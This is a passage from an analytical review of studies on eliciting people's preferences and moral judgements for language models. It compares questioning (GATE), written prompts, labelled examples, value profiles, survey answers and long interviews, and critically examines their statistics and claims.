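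People's answers differed, so agreement among them does not explain the lack of a clear winner. Across the test cases of all three domains, their verdicts had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, equivalent to a question that splits people roughly 78 to 22. Many questions divided people more evenly than this, and many others hardly divided them at all. This leaves room for a personal specification to help, though always predicting the majority's answer would already do well on many cases.

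### The missing comparison with examples

Ready-made examples were easy to find only for news, so nobody in the moral or email domain labelled an existing set of them. The experiment therefore cannot show whether questioning is better or worse than examples for learning moral judgements. Li and colleagues write that GATE matches "existing task specification methods" in moral reasoning, but the only such method they tested there was the user-written prompt. They also write in the introduction that open-ended questions outperform active learning in the email task, where they did not test active learning.

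The group that labelled cases invented by GPT-4 came closest to specifying moral values by example. But GPT-4 wrote each case after reading the earlier answers, and people could add reasons to their verdicts. Even if this group had clearly done better than the prompt writers, the result would not have shown whether the cases, their order or the added reasons were responsible. Labelling these cases is also a form of GATE, so it can't serve as the older method to compare GATE with.

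Li and colleagues could have filled the gap with modest effort. They wrote 28 bread cases for the test, and about 30 more would have been enough for a participant to label for five minutes. Thirty people could have labelled the new cases in a random order, and another thirty in an order chosen by active learning. Even the random order might have been informative, because exploratory runs with simulated users in the article domain found no significant difference between three ways of choosing the next example, one of which was random.

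### From the preprint to the conference paper

Both versions of the paper use the same 388 participants but describe the results differently. In the abstract of the 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues write that people's responses to GATE are "often more informative than user-written prompts or labels", without saying where this holds. In the introduction, they make the stronger claim that GATE methods "outperform existing prompting and labeling methods". Someone who read only the abstract and introduction could easily have believed that questioning did better in all three domains.

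The abstract of the 2025 conference paper drops the word "often", but it gives the result for each domain, including that in moral reasoning GATE only matches existing methods. The introduction now has "match or outperform" instead of "outperform". Apart from the plural "methods" for the moral domain, the new wording is a fairer summary of the same data.

The two versions also emphasise different kinds of questions. The preprint reports that GATE improved on prompts in 7 of 10 settings by the area under the curve, and in 6 of 10 by the absolute score. It singles out yes-or-no questions as the kind that always came out ahead. Three kinds of questioning in three domains make nine comparisons with prompts, so it is unclear how Li and colleagues counted ten. The conference paper leaves out these counts and emphasises open-ended questions. Neither choice is unreasonable, but the best of three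 variants in a domain will tend to look a little better than it is.

The conference paper involves 15 comparisons between a GATE variant and an older method, nine for articles and three in each of the other domains. If no method were better than another, a 5% threshold would still produce 0.75 significant differences on average. Li and colleagues mention no correction for multiple comparisons. Chance is unlikely to explain the article result, where open-ended questions beat all three older methods, but it could more easily explain the email result.

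### Checks on the result

To check whether the result depended on their scoring method, Li and colleagues ignored speed and compared only the final p(correct) after five minutes. GATE was still generally ahead, but the differences were not always significant. They conclude that GATE learns quickly and then levels off, and that further questions may not be worthwhile. Part of its advantage is therefore that it reaches a similar score sooner, which helps people who have only a minute to spare.

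A second check replaced p(correct) with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher number to a randomly chosen case where the person said "yes" than to a randomly chosen case where they said "no", with ties counting as half. Boris's table has four pairs of one "yes" case and one "no" case. Before GPT-4 had his rule, it ordered three pairs correctly but misordered the poor baker (0.4) and the parent (0.5), for an AUROC of 0.75. Afterwards it ordered all four correctly, for an AUROC of 1.

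AUROC ignores how confident the predictor is. If it had given Boris's four cases probabilities of 0.55, 0.54, 0.46 and 0.45, its AUROC would still be 1, but its average p(correct) would be only 0.545. By contrast, overconfidence can raise p(correct). Suppose the evidence supports a 0.7 probability of "yes". A predictor that reports 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one that reports 1 scores 0.7. A specification can therefore raise p(correct) just by making GPT-4 more confident, as long as the model is right more often than not.

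Measured by AUROC, GATE was again comparable to or better than the older methods, but the improvements over no information were smaller, particularly for open-ended questions, and varied much more from person to person. Statistical significance was also harder to establish. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's probabilities were inconsistent across questions, so that a 0.6 on one might mean the same as a 0.5 on another. It's also possible that people's longer answers to open-ended questions led to more confident predictions without helping GPT-4 as much to distinguish "yes" cases from "no" cases. The published results aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

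Li and colleagues also reran the predictions with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, using the transcripts that GPT-4 had already collected. Open-ended questions still significantly beat every older method for articles, and the moral result stayed much the same, but for emails open-ended questions fell behind. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's sensitivity to noise in people's answers. In their example, a participant answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, and later accepted "user@domain.edu", which GPT-4o had predicted they would reject. But the participant may have meant that a period is allowed but not required, in which case the two responses are consistent and GPT-4o misunderstood the first. Either way, the email result is not secure, because it changes with the model making the predictions.

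The last check used the open model Mixtral, in the article domain only. Li and colleagues write that they tested Mixtral's ability to generate open-ended questions, but the conditions they list are yes-or-no questions by Mixtral, yes-or-no questions by GPT-4, and user-written prompts, each with both models as predictors. Mixtral did about as well as GPT-4 at asking and at predicting, which makes it less likely that the article result is specific to one company's model. They chose articles because GPT-4 had done best there, so the check provides no evidence about moral judgements.

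### Mental effort

Questions are still worth using when they are only as accurate as a written prompt, if people find them easier. Before people saw the test cases, Li and colleagues asked them to rate how mentally demanding their method had been, from 1 (very little) to 7 (very high), using wording from a NASA workload questionnaire. People generally rated the interactive methods as less demanding than writing a prompt, and gave the lowest ratings to labelling cases and answering yes-or-no questions.

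Within GATE, open-ended questions gave the clearest gains in accuracy but were not the easiest to answer. Under Li and colleagues' formula for balancing effort against accuracy, a designer who gives effort a high weight might prefer yes-or-no questions, especially for the bread cases, where no method was clearly more accurate than another.

The abstract claims that questioning also takes less effort than labelling examples, but the text of the results doesn't support this, as it counts labelling among the least demanding activities. The comparison with prompts is limited too, because each person rated only the method they had used. The question also differed slightly, with prompt writers rating "writing your answer" and everyone else rating "interacting with the chatbot". A person might find the chatbot easy because answering took little work, or because it didn't ask about the hard parts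 of their view. Ratings of ease don't distinguish these reasons, and people were poor judges of coverage, since the prompt writers overestimated how well their paragraphs had captured their preferences.

### Sample size, subject and country

The moral comparison included 30 people who wrote prompts and about as many for each kind of questioning. With two groups of 30, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which would put the average person in the better group above about three quarters of the other group. If the true advantage of questioning were 0.3 standard deviations, the test would detect it only about one time in five. Li and colleagues would have needed about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. They acknowledge that they could not afford a larger sample and that this kept them from establishing significance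 in some domains.

The reported match between open-ended questions and prompts means only that no difference was detectable. The data are compatible with a useful advantage for questions, no difference, and probably a small advantage for prompts. Showing that two methods are equally good would take more participants than showing that one is much better.

The email groups were smaller still, with 19 or 20 people answering questions and 26 writing prompts. They mixed Prolific users with computer science students, and Li and colleagues do not report how many students were in each group. Students who know the rules for email addresses may describe them better and judge them differently, so an uneven split could have affected the result.

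All the moral evidence concerns one act, stealing a loaf of bread. People can write down their view of it in a few minutes, and GPT-4's training data presumably includes many discussions of it, because it is a stock example in ethics. A subject such as how much to sacrifice for an ageing parent may take longer to write about and appear less in the training data. The experiment doesn't show whether questions would help more with such a subject, because people would forget to mention so much in writing, or help less, because five minutes would barely be enough to begin discussing it.

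Finally, everyone in the sample spoke English and lived in the United States. Views of property, charity and the duties of the state vary between countries, and so does the accuracy of a language model's predictions before it has any information about the person. If GPT-4 already predicts American views fairly well, any method has less room to improve its predictions. Both prompts and questions might produce larger gains in a country whose views it predicts less accurately.

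### Later experiments

By October 2026, GPT-4 was several generations out of date. Newer models might ask better questions, but they might also make better use of a written prompt, so it is hard to predict how the results would change. Searches found no repeat of the experiment that used human participants and a model from 2025 or 2026, although one may exist. Li and colleagues compared GATE's effects on simulated users with its effects on people, but the two did not agree for moral reasoning.

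The nearest follow-up is the study of OPEN by Handa and colleagues, but it covered only news and had no group that wrote prompts. In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2026) trained a model to ask better questions by showing it both successful and unsuccessful conversations. They reported a 9.32% improvement over earlier training methods, but a language model played the users and GPT-4 judged the responses, so no person's judgements were involved. The extended version, *TO-GATE* (2025), acknowledges that results with real people could differ slightly.

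*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) provides some further evidence, from outside morality, that an interview helps. A language model interviewed people about their taste in images, and a prediction system used the answers to estimate how they would rate new images. Across 30 participants, the system lost its advantage over a standard deep-learning predictor when the researchers removed the interview data. They did not replace the interview with a written description, so the result does not show whether a paragraph about each person's taste would have worked as well.

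*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that is more relevant to moral judgements. Andreas also co-wrote the GATE paper. The experiment addresses the task ambiguity that arises when two options differ in many ways at once. A language model writes reasons for choosing each side of many everyday dilemmas, then condenses the reasons into ten dimensions, such as moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. A statistical model uses a person's choices to estimate how much each dimension matters to them.

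In the moral part of the study, 450 participants each made 20 choices about which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. One group only made choices. For the other two groups, after each choice, the system stated in plain language what it inferred about three of the dimensions. People in one of these groups could accept or remove each inference, and people in the other could change it on a five-level scale. To measure accuracy, Wojtowicz and colleagues left out one choice at a time and predicted it from the rest.

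Accepting or removing inferences raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points compared with using the same people's choices alone, and using the scale raised it by 2.3 points, both significant gains. So people's comments on a model's inferences about their moral views can provide information that their choices do not. Each group had about 150 people, and the researchers compared two predictors for the same person, which makes a small improvement much easier to detect than in the GATE experiment.

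In a parallel study with 449 people choosing films, the scale added 2.6 points, but accepting or removing inferences added nothing. People who accepted or removed inferences still preferred the profile that included their corrections, so their approval was a poor guide to whether it predicted their choices better. This is a reason to be careful with participants' ratings of how well a system has understood them.

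In the group that only made choices, using the ten dimensions instead of ten random combinations of features raised accuracy by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, a larger gain than the corrections produced. The language model's knowledge of what might matter to people therefore helped considerably even without corrections. With the settings Wojtowicz and colleagues used in the live sessions, corrections helped most after only a few choices, and less as choices accumulated. GATE's advantage in the earlier experiment also came early and then levelled off.

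This experiment shows the value of adding verbal feedback to moral choices, though correcting the inferences took extra effort. Nobody wrote a description of their values or answered an open-ended question, so the experiment doesn't show whether Carmen would be better served by spending the same few minutes writing down her rule about need and harm.

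## How much does a model learn from a written profile, past judgements or a long interview?

Participants in the GATE and OPEN experiments had five minutes to show what they wanted. Other researchers have collected long questionnaires, hundreds of survey answers or two-hour interviews from each person. These richer specifications usually lead to better predictions, but their length doesn't reliably indicate how much a model learns from them. In some tests, a model did worse with more text about a person than with less.

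### Selecting values from a profile

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied how to tell a model about a person's values when that person asks for advice. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes achievement, caring, tradition and dominance. A sample of 959 American adults answered a 57-item questionnaire about how closely they resembled the people it described. The researchers scored each value relative to the person's own average, so a positive score means that value matters to the person more than most of the others do.

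They chose 152 of these profiles to be as different from each other as possible and paired them with dilemmas written by language models. In one dilemma, someone is offered a funded six-month residency to document street vendors, but three older neighbours and a sister with newborn twins rely on their help.

The full-profile prompt defined all 19 values and sorted them into five bands, from strongly prioritised to much lower priority. The targeted prompt named only two values to follow. To choose them, the system had a language model rate each value's relevance to the dilemma (0, 0.5 or 1), then multiplied that rating by the person's score for that value. Suppose the person with the residency offer has the following invented scores.

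| Value | Person's score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Independence | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Dependability | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Caring | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prompt would name independence and achievement but leave out wealth, even though wealth has the highest score. It also lists up to two relevant values that the person scores below their own average, with an instruction to give these less weight.

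Another language model then rated how strongly the advice expressed each value. The reported correlation compares the order of these ratings with the order of the person's own scores, counting only the values relevant to the dilemma. It is 1 if the two orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. In the example, the correlation would be 0.8 if the ratings put the four relevant values in the person's order but with dependability and caring swapped.

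| What the model had | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Full profile | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 0.343 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.249 | – |
| Activation steering and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 0.543 | – |
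| Fine-tuning and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 0.593 | – |

A person's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation were almost useless here. The targeted prompt did better than the full profile on all three models, although the full profile covers every value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the full profile did worse because the model has to work out which of the 19 values are relevant to the dilemma.

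A further test on Llama suggests a more specific reason for the targeted prompt's advantage. When the researchers removed its list of values to play down, its correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, close to the full profile's 0.292 in the main run. Most of the gain therefore came from the contrast between values to follow and values to play down. The full profile makes this contrast less clear because it describes every score between −0.5 and 0.5 as near average, whereas the targeted prompt would list a relevant value with a score of −0.2 as a lower priority.

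Models can easily follow a single value. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) told a 13-billion-parameter model to reply in line with one named value, and a score for the presence of that value rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Dilemmas are harder because the model needs information about which value should take priority.

The measure also somewhat favours the targeted prompt, because the same relevance ratings are used to choose the prompt's values and the values that count towards the correlation.

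Activation steering adds a precomputed pattern to the model's internal state as it writes. The fine-tuning method, LoRA-DPO, trains a small set of extra weights for each value, using pairs of replies that do and do not express it. Neither method gives the model more information about the person, since the patterns and weights for each value are the same for everyone. The rise on Llama from 0.372 to 0.522 therefore shows how much a model can fail to act on information it already has. A language model rated the reasoning lower for fine-tuning with the targeted prompt (3.41 out of 5) than for the unpersonalised model (4.00), although human raters saw a smaller drop.

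These correlations are only weak evidence about whether the advice matched what the person would have decided, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that they did not aim to predict choices. Advice to Carmen could stress caring, as her profile might, and still reach a different verdict from hers about the parent short of food. The differences in the text were also subtle. When 51 people rated how strongly Llama's replies expressed the selected values, the targeted prompt raised the average rating only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale.

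### Predicting answers from earlier answers

Surveys allow a more direct test, because researchers can hide some of a person's answers and ask a model to predict them from the rest. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) did this with the World Values Survey, which VISTA later used. Their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, turns the answers of about 93,000 people into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model reads up to 200 of a person's statements and predicts their answers to 39 other questions. The researchers tested this on 800 people with three sets of questions.

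They scored the predictions in two ways. The coarse score treats similar answers, such as "very secure" and "quite secure", as the same, and the fine score treats them as different.

| Basis for the prediction | Coarse answers | Fine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
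| The commonest answer among other respondents | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| The commonest answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 200 statements, no training | 54.3% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 200 statements, after training | 74.7% | 60.6% |

When given 200 of a person's own statements, GPT-4o was less accurate than guessing the most popular answer. On the fine version, it also did worse with the statements than with demographics alone. The statements were still informative, since the much smaller Llama model used them well once Jiang and colleagues had trained it on other people's answers to the same questions. GPT-4o had never been shown how answers to different survey questions are related, so it had to guess from general knowledge.

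The benefit of knowing someone's earlier answers also depended on the subject. On the coarse version, the statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 37% to 73% for religious values and from 66% to 78% for ethical values and norms, but made no difference for economic values. The comparison by subject has no baseline of always guessing the most common answer, so some of the gain for ethics may just come from GPT-4o learning what most people say. The survey also measures general attitudes, whereas the bread cases call for verdicts on particular acts.

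In many applications, a system has a person's past ratings but nothing they have written about their values. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model turn such ratings into a short description of the person's values. They compared how well the original ratings, this written profile and demographics each predicted the person's other ratings. To make the comparison fair, they trained a separate predictor for each of the three and tested it on people who were not in its training data.

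Their measure is called usable information. It is the average of

log₂ p(correct) with the specification − log₂ p(correct) without it

If Boris's rule raises p(correct) from 0.5 to 0.8 on some case, the rule supplies 0.68 bits on that case. The same rule may supply less to a weaker predictor, so this measures what a particular kind of model can extract. A long text may contain a lot of information that the model cannot use.

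On all four larger datasets, the original ratings helped most. Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70% of the usable information and did better than demographics, except on a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology are very informative. For opinions and ratings of toxic language, sorting people into eight groups with one shared profile each worked about as well as giving everyone their own. Much of the information in those profiles was about which of a few common outlooks the person had.

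One of the four datasets covers moral judgements, but each of its "raters" is a value, right or duty, such as individual liberty, rather than a person. The ratings show how that value applies to an act. A model can learn from them that a belief in liberty favours letting people choose not to get a vaccine. The dataset does not cover the harder question of how a person like Carmen weighs liberty against everything else she cares about.

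Sorensen and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy in return for a written profile that people can read and correct. They also suggest that people could create their own profiles in an interview, which would let them choose what to reveal.

### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of interviews, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. It followed an existing protocol that begins with the person's life story and moves on to social issues, and it improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for money. They repeated these measures two weeks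 later.

In the study's current version, Claude Opus 5.5 receives one kind of information about a person and predicts their answers to 150 survey questions. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview, and when the model received survey answers, they withheld the ones it had to predict.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
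| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview added 9 percentage points to what the model could predict from demographics, while the self-written paragraph added nothing. But the self-written paragraph is a poor substitute for the user-written prompts in the GATE experiment, because people described their background and personality without tailoring it to the questions the model would have to answer.

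An earlier version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, is known for the finding that the simulated people reached 85% of the participants' own consistency, as *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports. In the current version, the interview result divided by the retest result is 87%. But predicting the most common answer in the sample for everyone would score 75% on the same scale. A better measure is how far the interview moves predictions from the most common answer towards the retest result. The interview covers half of that distance, and the interview and survey together cover two thirds.

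A predictor's accuracy can also exceed the retest result. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time. Their answers on two independent occasions will agree 68% of the time, but a predictor that always says "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

The interview and the survey also each improved predictions of personality, but neither improved predictions of what people did with real money. In the economic games, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey together, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeated choices. Even a two-hour interview may therefore do little to help predict how someone will act when being generous costs them money.

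### Questions built around examples

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that combines examples, questions and written rules. CLIPR starts with about ten example requests, each with several possible actions but no indication of which one the user prefers. A language model looks for differences between the actions that the conversation has not yet covered, and asks the user about them. When the model assesses that it has enough information, or reaches a limit on the number of questions, it writes a numbered list of rules.

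CLIPR could start with the four bread cases, without anyone's verdicts. Ideally, it would identify that they differ in need, danger to life and harm to the owner, ask Carmen how each matters to her, and write down her rule.

CLIPR keeps learning after its initial questions. The user accepts or rejects each decision, and if accuracy falls unusually far, the system may ask another question and propose new rules. It adopts them only if they do at least as well as the current rules on decisions the user has already judged.

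The main comparison covers three household tasks: choosing items in a kitchen, putting objects away and fetching objects according to a ranking. A language model played a user with fixed preferences. The results are averages over four models.

| Method | Kitchen | Putting away | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| Unlabelled examples | 54.9% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
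| Labelled examples | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| Rules written from labelled examples (TidyBot) | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Questions and answers as a transcript (GATE) | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| Repeated corrections by the user (CIPHER) | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |

CLIPR had the highest average on every task, though its lead over labelled examples in the kitchen is far too small to matter given the variation between models. Labelled examples did much better than GATE in the kitchen, but they were useless for fetching objects, where GATE scored twice as high. The fetching task used a strict order of preference within each of ten categories, such as fizzy drinks and fruit. About ten labelled choices can't reveal all of these orders, but a user can state a whole order in one sentence.

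Hyk and Saisubramanian attribute CLIPR's advantage over GATE to writing the answers up as rules. Their experiment does not isolate that cause, because CLIPR also uses the example requests to choose its questions and learns from the user's later reactions. Even when CLIPR started with no rules, those reactions raised its accuracy significantly above the no-information level on all three tasks.

In a study with 30 people, CLIPR was right in 84.0% of kitchen scenarios similar to its examples, compared with 69.5% for GATE. In new kinds of scenarios, the figures were 87.3% and 85.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. If CLIPR's rules were the main reason for its advantage, the advantage should have carried over to the new scenarios. The results fit better with the explanation that the examples helped CLIPR ask about the right things, but this is tentative because only 14 scenarios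 were similar to the examples. Participants also found CLIPR less effort than the other methods, and nearly all agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately. None of the tasks involved a moral judgement.

### Amount, form and interaction

More information about a person improves predictions, but the gains shrink quickly. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the first 50 statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy on coarse answers by 5.8 percentage points, and another 150 added only 2.9. In the study by Park and colleagues, using either the interview or the survey answers beat always guessing the most common answer by about 10 points. Using both beat it by 13.5 points, so much of the information in the two overlapped.

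Park and colleagues also trained an open model on other participants' answers to the target questions, which raised its accuracy with the interview and survey from 69.0% to 75.2%. A model trained the same way but given only demographics reached 62.2%, so the training taught the model how to use a detailed specification but could not replace one.

The form of a specification affects how much a model learns from it, even when the source information is the same. The clearest evidence comes from the value profiles by Sorensen and colleagues, which are derived from the same ratings they are compared with. Converting those ratings to text lost up to 30% of the usable information. TidyBot's rules also did worse than labelled examples on two of the three household tasks. Written rules therefore don't improve predictions merely by being explicit. Targeted prompts did better than the full profile because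 they added a judgement about which values matter in the case at hand and which should give way.

The effect of interaction is the hardest to isolate. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interviewer adapted its follow-up questions to each person, yet the transcripts predicted survey answers no better than a fixed questionnaire did. The questionnaire had an advantage because its questions resembled the ones to be predicted, while the interview covered people's whole lives. None of the five kinds of simulation used an interview without follow-up questions, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures what the follow-ups contributed. CLIPR's comparison with labelled examples has the same problem. Its users answered questions that depended on their earlier replies, but they could also reply in whole sentences, which may have mattered more than the order of the questions for a ranking of fizzy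 drinks.

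## Why might answering questions convey more than writing a prompt or labelling cases?

Li and colleagues designed their experiment to measure whether questions work better, not why. There are several possible reasons. When writing a prompt, people may leave things out because nothing reminds them, or they may describe their own rules wrongly. An answer in words can also carry more information than a "yes" or "no" label. Any specification helps only where people disagree and the predictor can use what it reads.

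Li and colleagues did not test these four explanations separately, so all four are inferences made afterwards about their result. Other researchers have tested two of them directly, in experiments on what people forget to mention and on when language teaches better than examples, but the learners in those experiments were not language models.

### Recognition and recall

It is easier to recognise that something matters when a question mentions it than to recall it without help while writing a prompt. Suppose Carmen thinks stealing bread is right only when the thief is in need and the baker is not harmed. She might write a whole paragraph without thinking of the baker, but if a system asked her whether it matters that the baker is poor, she would say "yes" at once.

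People who wrote prompts in the GATE experiment overestimated how fully they had described their preferences. Just after writing, they rated how comprehensive their description was on a scale from 1 to 7. After judging the test cases, they rated how well their text had covered the issues in those cases. The average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for bread.

Not all of this fall is due to forgetting, because the two ratings measure slightly different things. A paragraph can describe Carmen's view faithfully without settling an unusual case the researchers invented. People also overrate methods other than written prompts. In Handa and colleagues' study of news preferences, people chose between pairs of articles described by GPT-4 and felt that these questions covered their preferences well, but their ratings dropped significantly once they saw the test articles.

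The larger fall for articles fits the main result, since questions clearly beat prompts for articles but not for bread. Another set of ratings fits less well. Li and colleagues asked participants how much the chatbot had raised aspects of their preferences that they had not considered before, and GATE did this more for bread and email addresses than for articles. If raising new considerations were GATE's main benefit, its advantage should have been clearest for bread.

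The two sets of ratings may be consistent, because people can fail to mention things they have already considered. A keen cook who forgets to write about food will not find a question about recipes novel, but the answer will still improve the predictions. Nobody has checked whether such omissions explain the article result. Checking would require comparing what each prompt left out with the test cases that the predictor got wrong.

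Research on decision-making gives stronger evidence that people omit things that matter to them. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies in which people listed their objectives for important decisions. Participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant, and they considered the omitted objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed. The paper also reports the same pattern in a case study of strategic decisions at a technology company.

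Two years later, in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, the same researchers studied why people leave out objectives and how to help them list more (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010). They found that people consider too narrow a range of objectives and don't think deeply enough to name every objective within that range. In three experiments, people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were given the names of categories, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Sample objectives, and challenges without the warning, helped less.

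This matters for GATE because neither of the successful remedies depended on a conversation. A list of topics and a warning could go at the top of the box where people write their prompts. If that helped people remember most of what they would otherwise forget, the advantage of questions over prompts would come from the reminders rather than the interaction.

Suggestions from writing tools can be useful, but it is easy to overestimate their novelty. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a system that generates 30 versions of a text, finds the main ways in which they differ, and turns these into labelled sliders such as "Formality" or "Urgency". Sixteen people revised drafts both with the sliders and by typing instructions. All of them agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. But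 one participant already wanted the description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable and lacked a word for it. This participant was glad to find a slider labelled "Dissonance" and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it".

Participants gave these ratings after using the sliders, so they had to guess what they would otherwise have asked for. They may also have come to want some changes because the system offered them. In a smaller comparison, eight other people judged lists of possible controls, including some that an OpenAI chat model had suggested. They found 84% of the model's suggestions useful, but only 17% both useful and unexpected. By that measure, people would have thought of about four in five of the useful suggestions anyway. This comparison is more relevant to GATE than the main study is, because GATE also relies on a language model to guess what might matter. However, eight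 people judging labels is very little evidence.

Recognition cannot explain why open-ended questions work better than labelled examples for articles, because a person who labels an article about cooking gets the same reminder as one who answers a question about cooking. The labeller may get the reminder later if the first several articles are about other things, but that difference comes from the choice of cases.

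### Mistaken descriptions of one's own rules

People can also write down something that is not true of them. The participant who wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, and then accepted one ending in .edu, may have forgotten about universities. Stating a wrong rule like this can make GPT-4's predictions less accurate than not mentioning endings at all. Suppose that before reading the prompt, GPT-4 would give an ordinary .edu address a 0.9 probability of being acceptable to this person. A prompt that did not mention endings would leave the probability near 0.9, but the stated rule might lower it to 0.2, so p(correct) would fall by 0.7. Mistakes like this could explain why prompts did so badly in the email domain, but Li and colleagues do not report how common they were.

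A person who labels cases does not have to state a rule, so they cannot state it wrongly. This may be why labelling invented cases was the only kind of GATE that did significantly better than no information for email addresses. But open-ended questions, which also ask people to describe their rules, still did significantly better than prompts in that domain. A narrow question may help people notice exceptions. Someone asked which endings they would accept has more reason to think of .edu than someone asked to describe the whole format at once. The benefit would again come from reminding people, and would not show that they know their rules better when a chatbot asks.

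Handa and colleagues tested people's self-knowledge more directly. They asked news readers to rank the ten features in OPEN by importance, converted the rankings into weights using either equal or exponential steps between ranks, and used those weights to predict which articles the same readers would choose. The rankings predicted the readers' choices poorly, and the weights OPEN learned predicted them better. Handa and colleagues conclude that written specifications such as prompts may be less useful than methods that track precise weights.

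But even a perfectly accurate ranking leaves out a lot. Two readers who both rank science first, then food, politics and sport, could still choose differently between an article on the science of sport and one on the politics of food.

| | Science | Food | Politics | Sport | Science of sport | Politics of food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Second reader | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

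The last two columns give the total weight of the features in each article. The first reader would probably choose the science of sport, and the second would probably choose the politics of food, although both reported their rankings correctly. Handa and colleagues found that OPEN also predicted less well when they reduced its learned weights to a ranking. Part of the failure of people's rankings therefore comes from the ranking format, and only the rest can come from poor self-knowledge.

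The finding is also not evidence that questions are better than prompts in general. A prompt can state how strong a preference is, as in "I love science and never read about sport", and an answer to an open-ended question is as much a self-report as a prompt is. If people misjudge their own priorities, the best remedy is to observe their choices, either by giving them cases to label or by checking their stated rules against a few cases. GATE could check rules this way if it instructed the language model to look for contradictions as well as new aspects.

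### How much an answer can convey

Identifying one of four equally likely bread rules takes 2 bits of information. A "yes" or "no" label provides at most 1 bit, so a single label isn't enough, but one accurate sentence can be. If Carmen writes "only if they need it and the owner won't suffer", she rules out Anna, Boris and David together. With 1,000 equally likely rules, it would take about ten labels to identify the right one, even if the cases were perfectly chosen, while one sentence might still be enough.

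This limits how much labels can convey, but it doesn't show how much sentences actually convey. In practice, open answers have three drawbacks, one of which is that they take longer. If Carmen needs 30 seconds to write her sentence and 5 seconds to label a case, she could label six cases in the same time, which could convey up to 6 bits in total. Labelling is the worse use of that time mainly when the cases are repetitive, as randomly chosen news articles often will be.

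A written prompt can also convey less because it is vague. Boris and Carmen might both write that taking bread is fine if someone really needs it. That sentence at best narrows the four rules to two, which provides 1 bit of information, the same as a single label on the case of the parent short of food.

Open answers also require self-knowledge. Someone may judge every bread case with confidence and still be unable to say what the verdicts have in common. That person's labels are as useful as anyone else's, but their general statements may be wrong.

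This explanation can account for open-ended questions beating labelled articles, but not for questions beating prompts, since people write both prompts and open-ended answers in free text. In the preprint, yes-or-no questions scored higher than prompts in every domain, even though a prompt can hold far more information than a handful of yes-or-no answers. Participants could add comments to those answers, which narrows this difference, but the result still suggests that prompt writers were not using all the room they had.

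### When telling works better than showing

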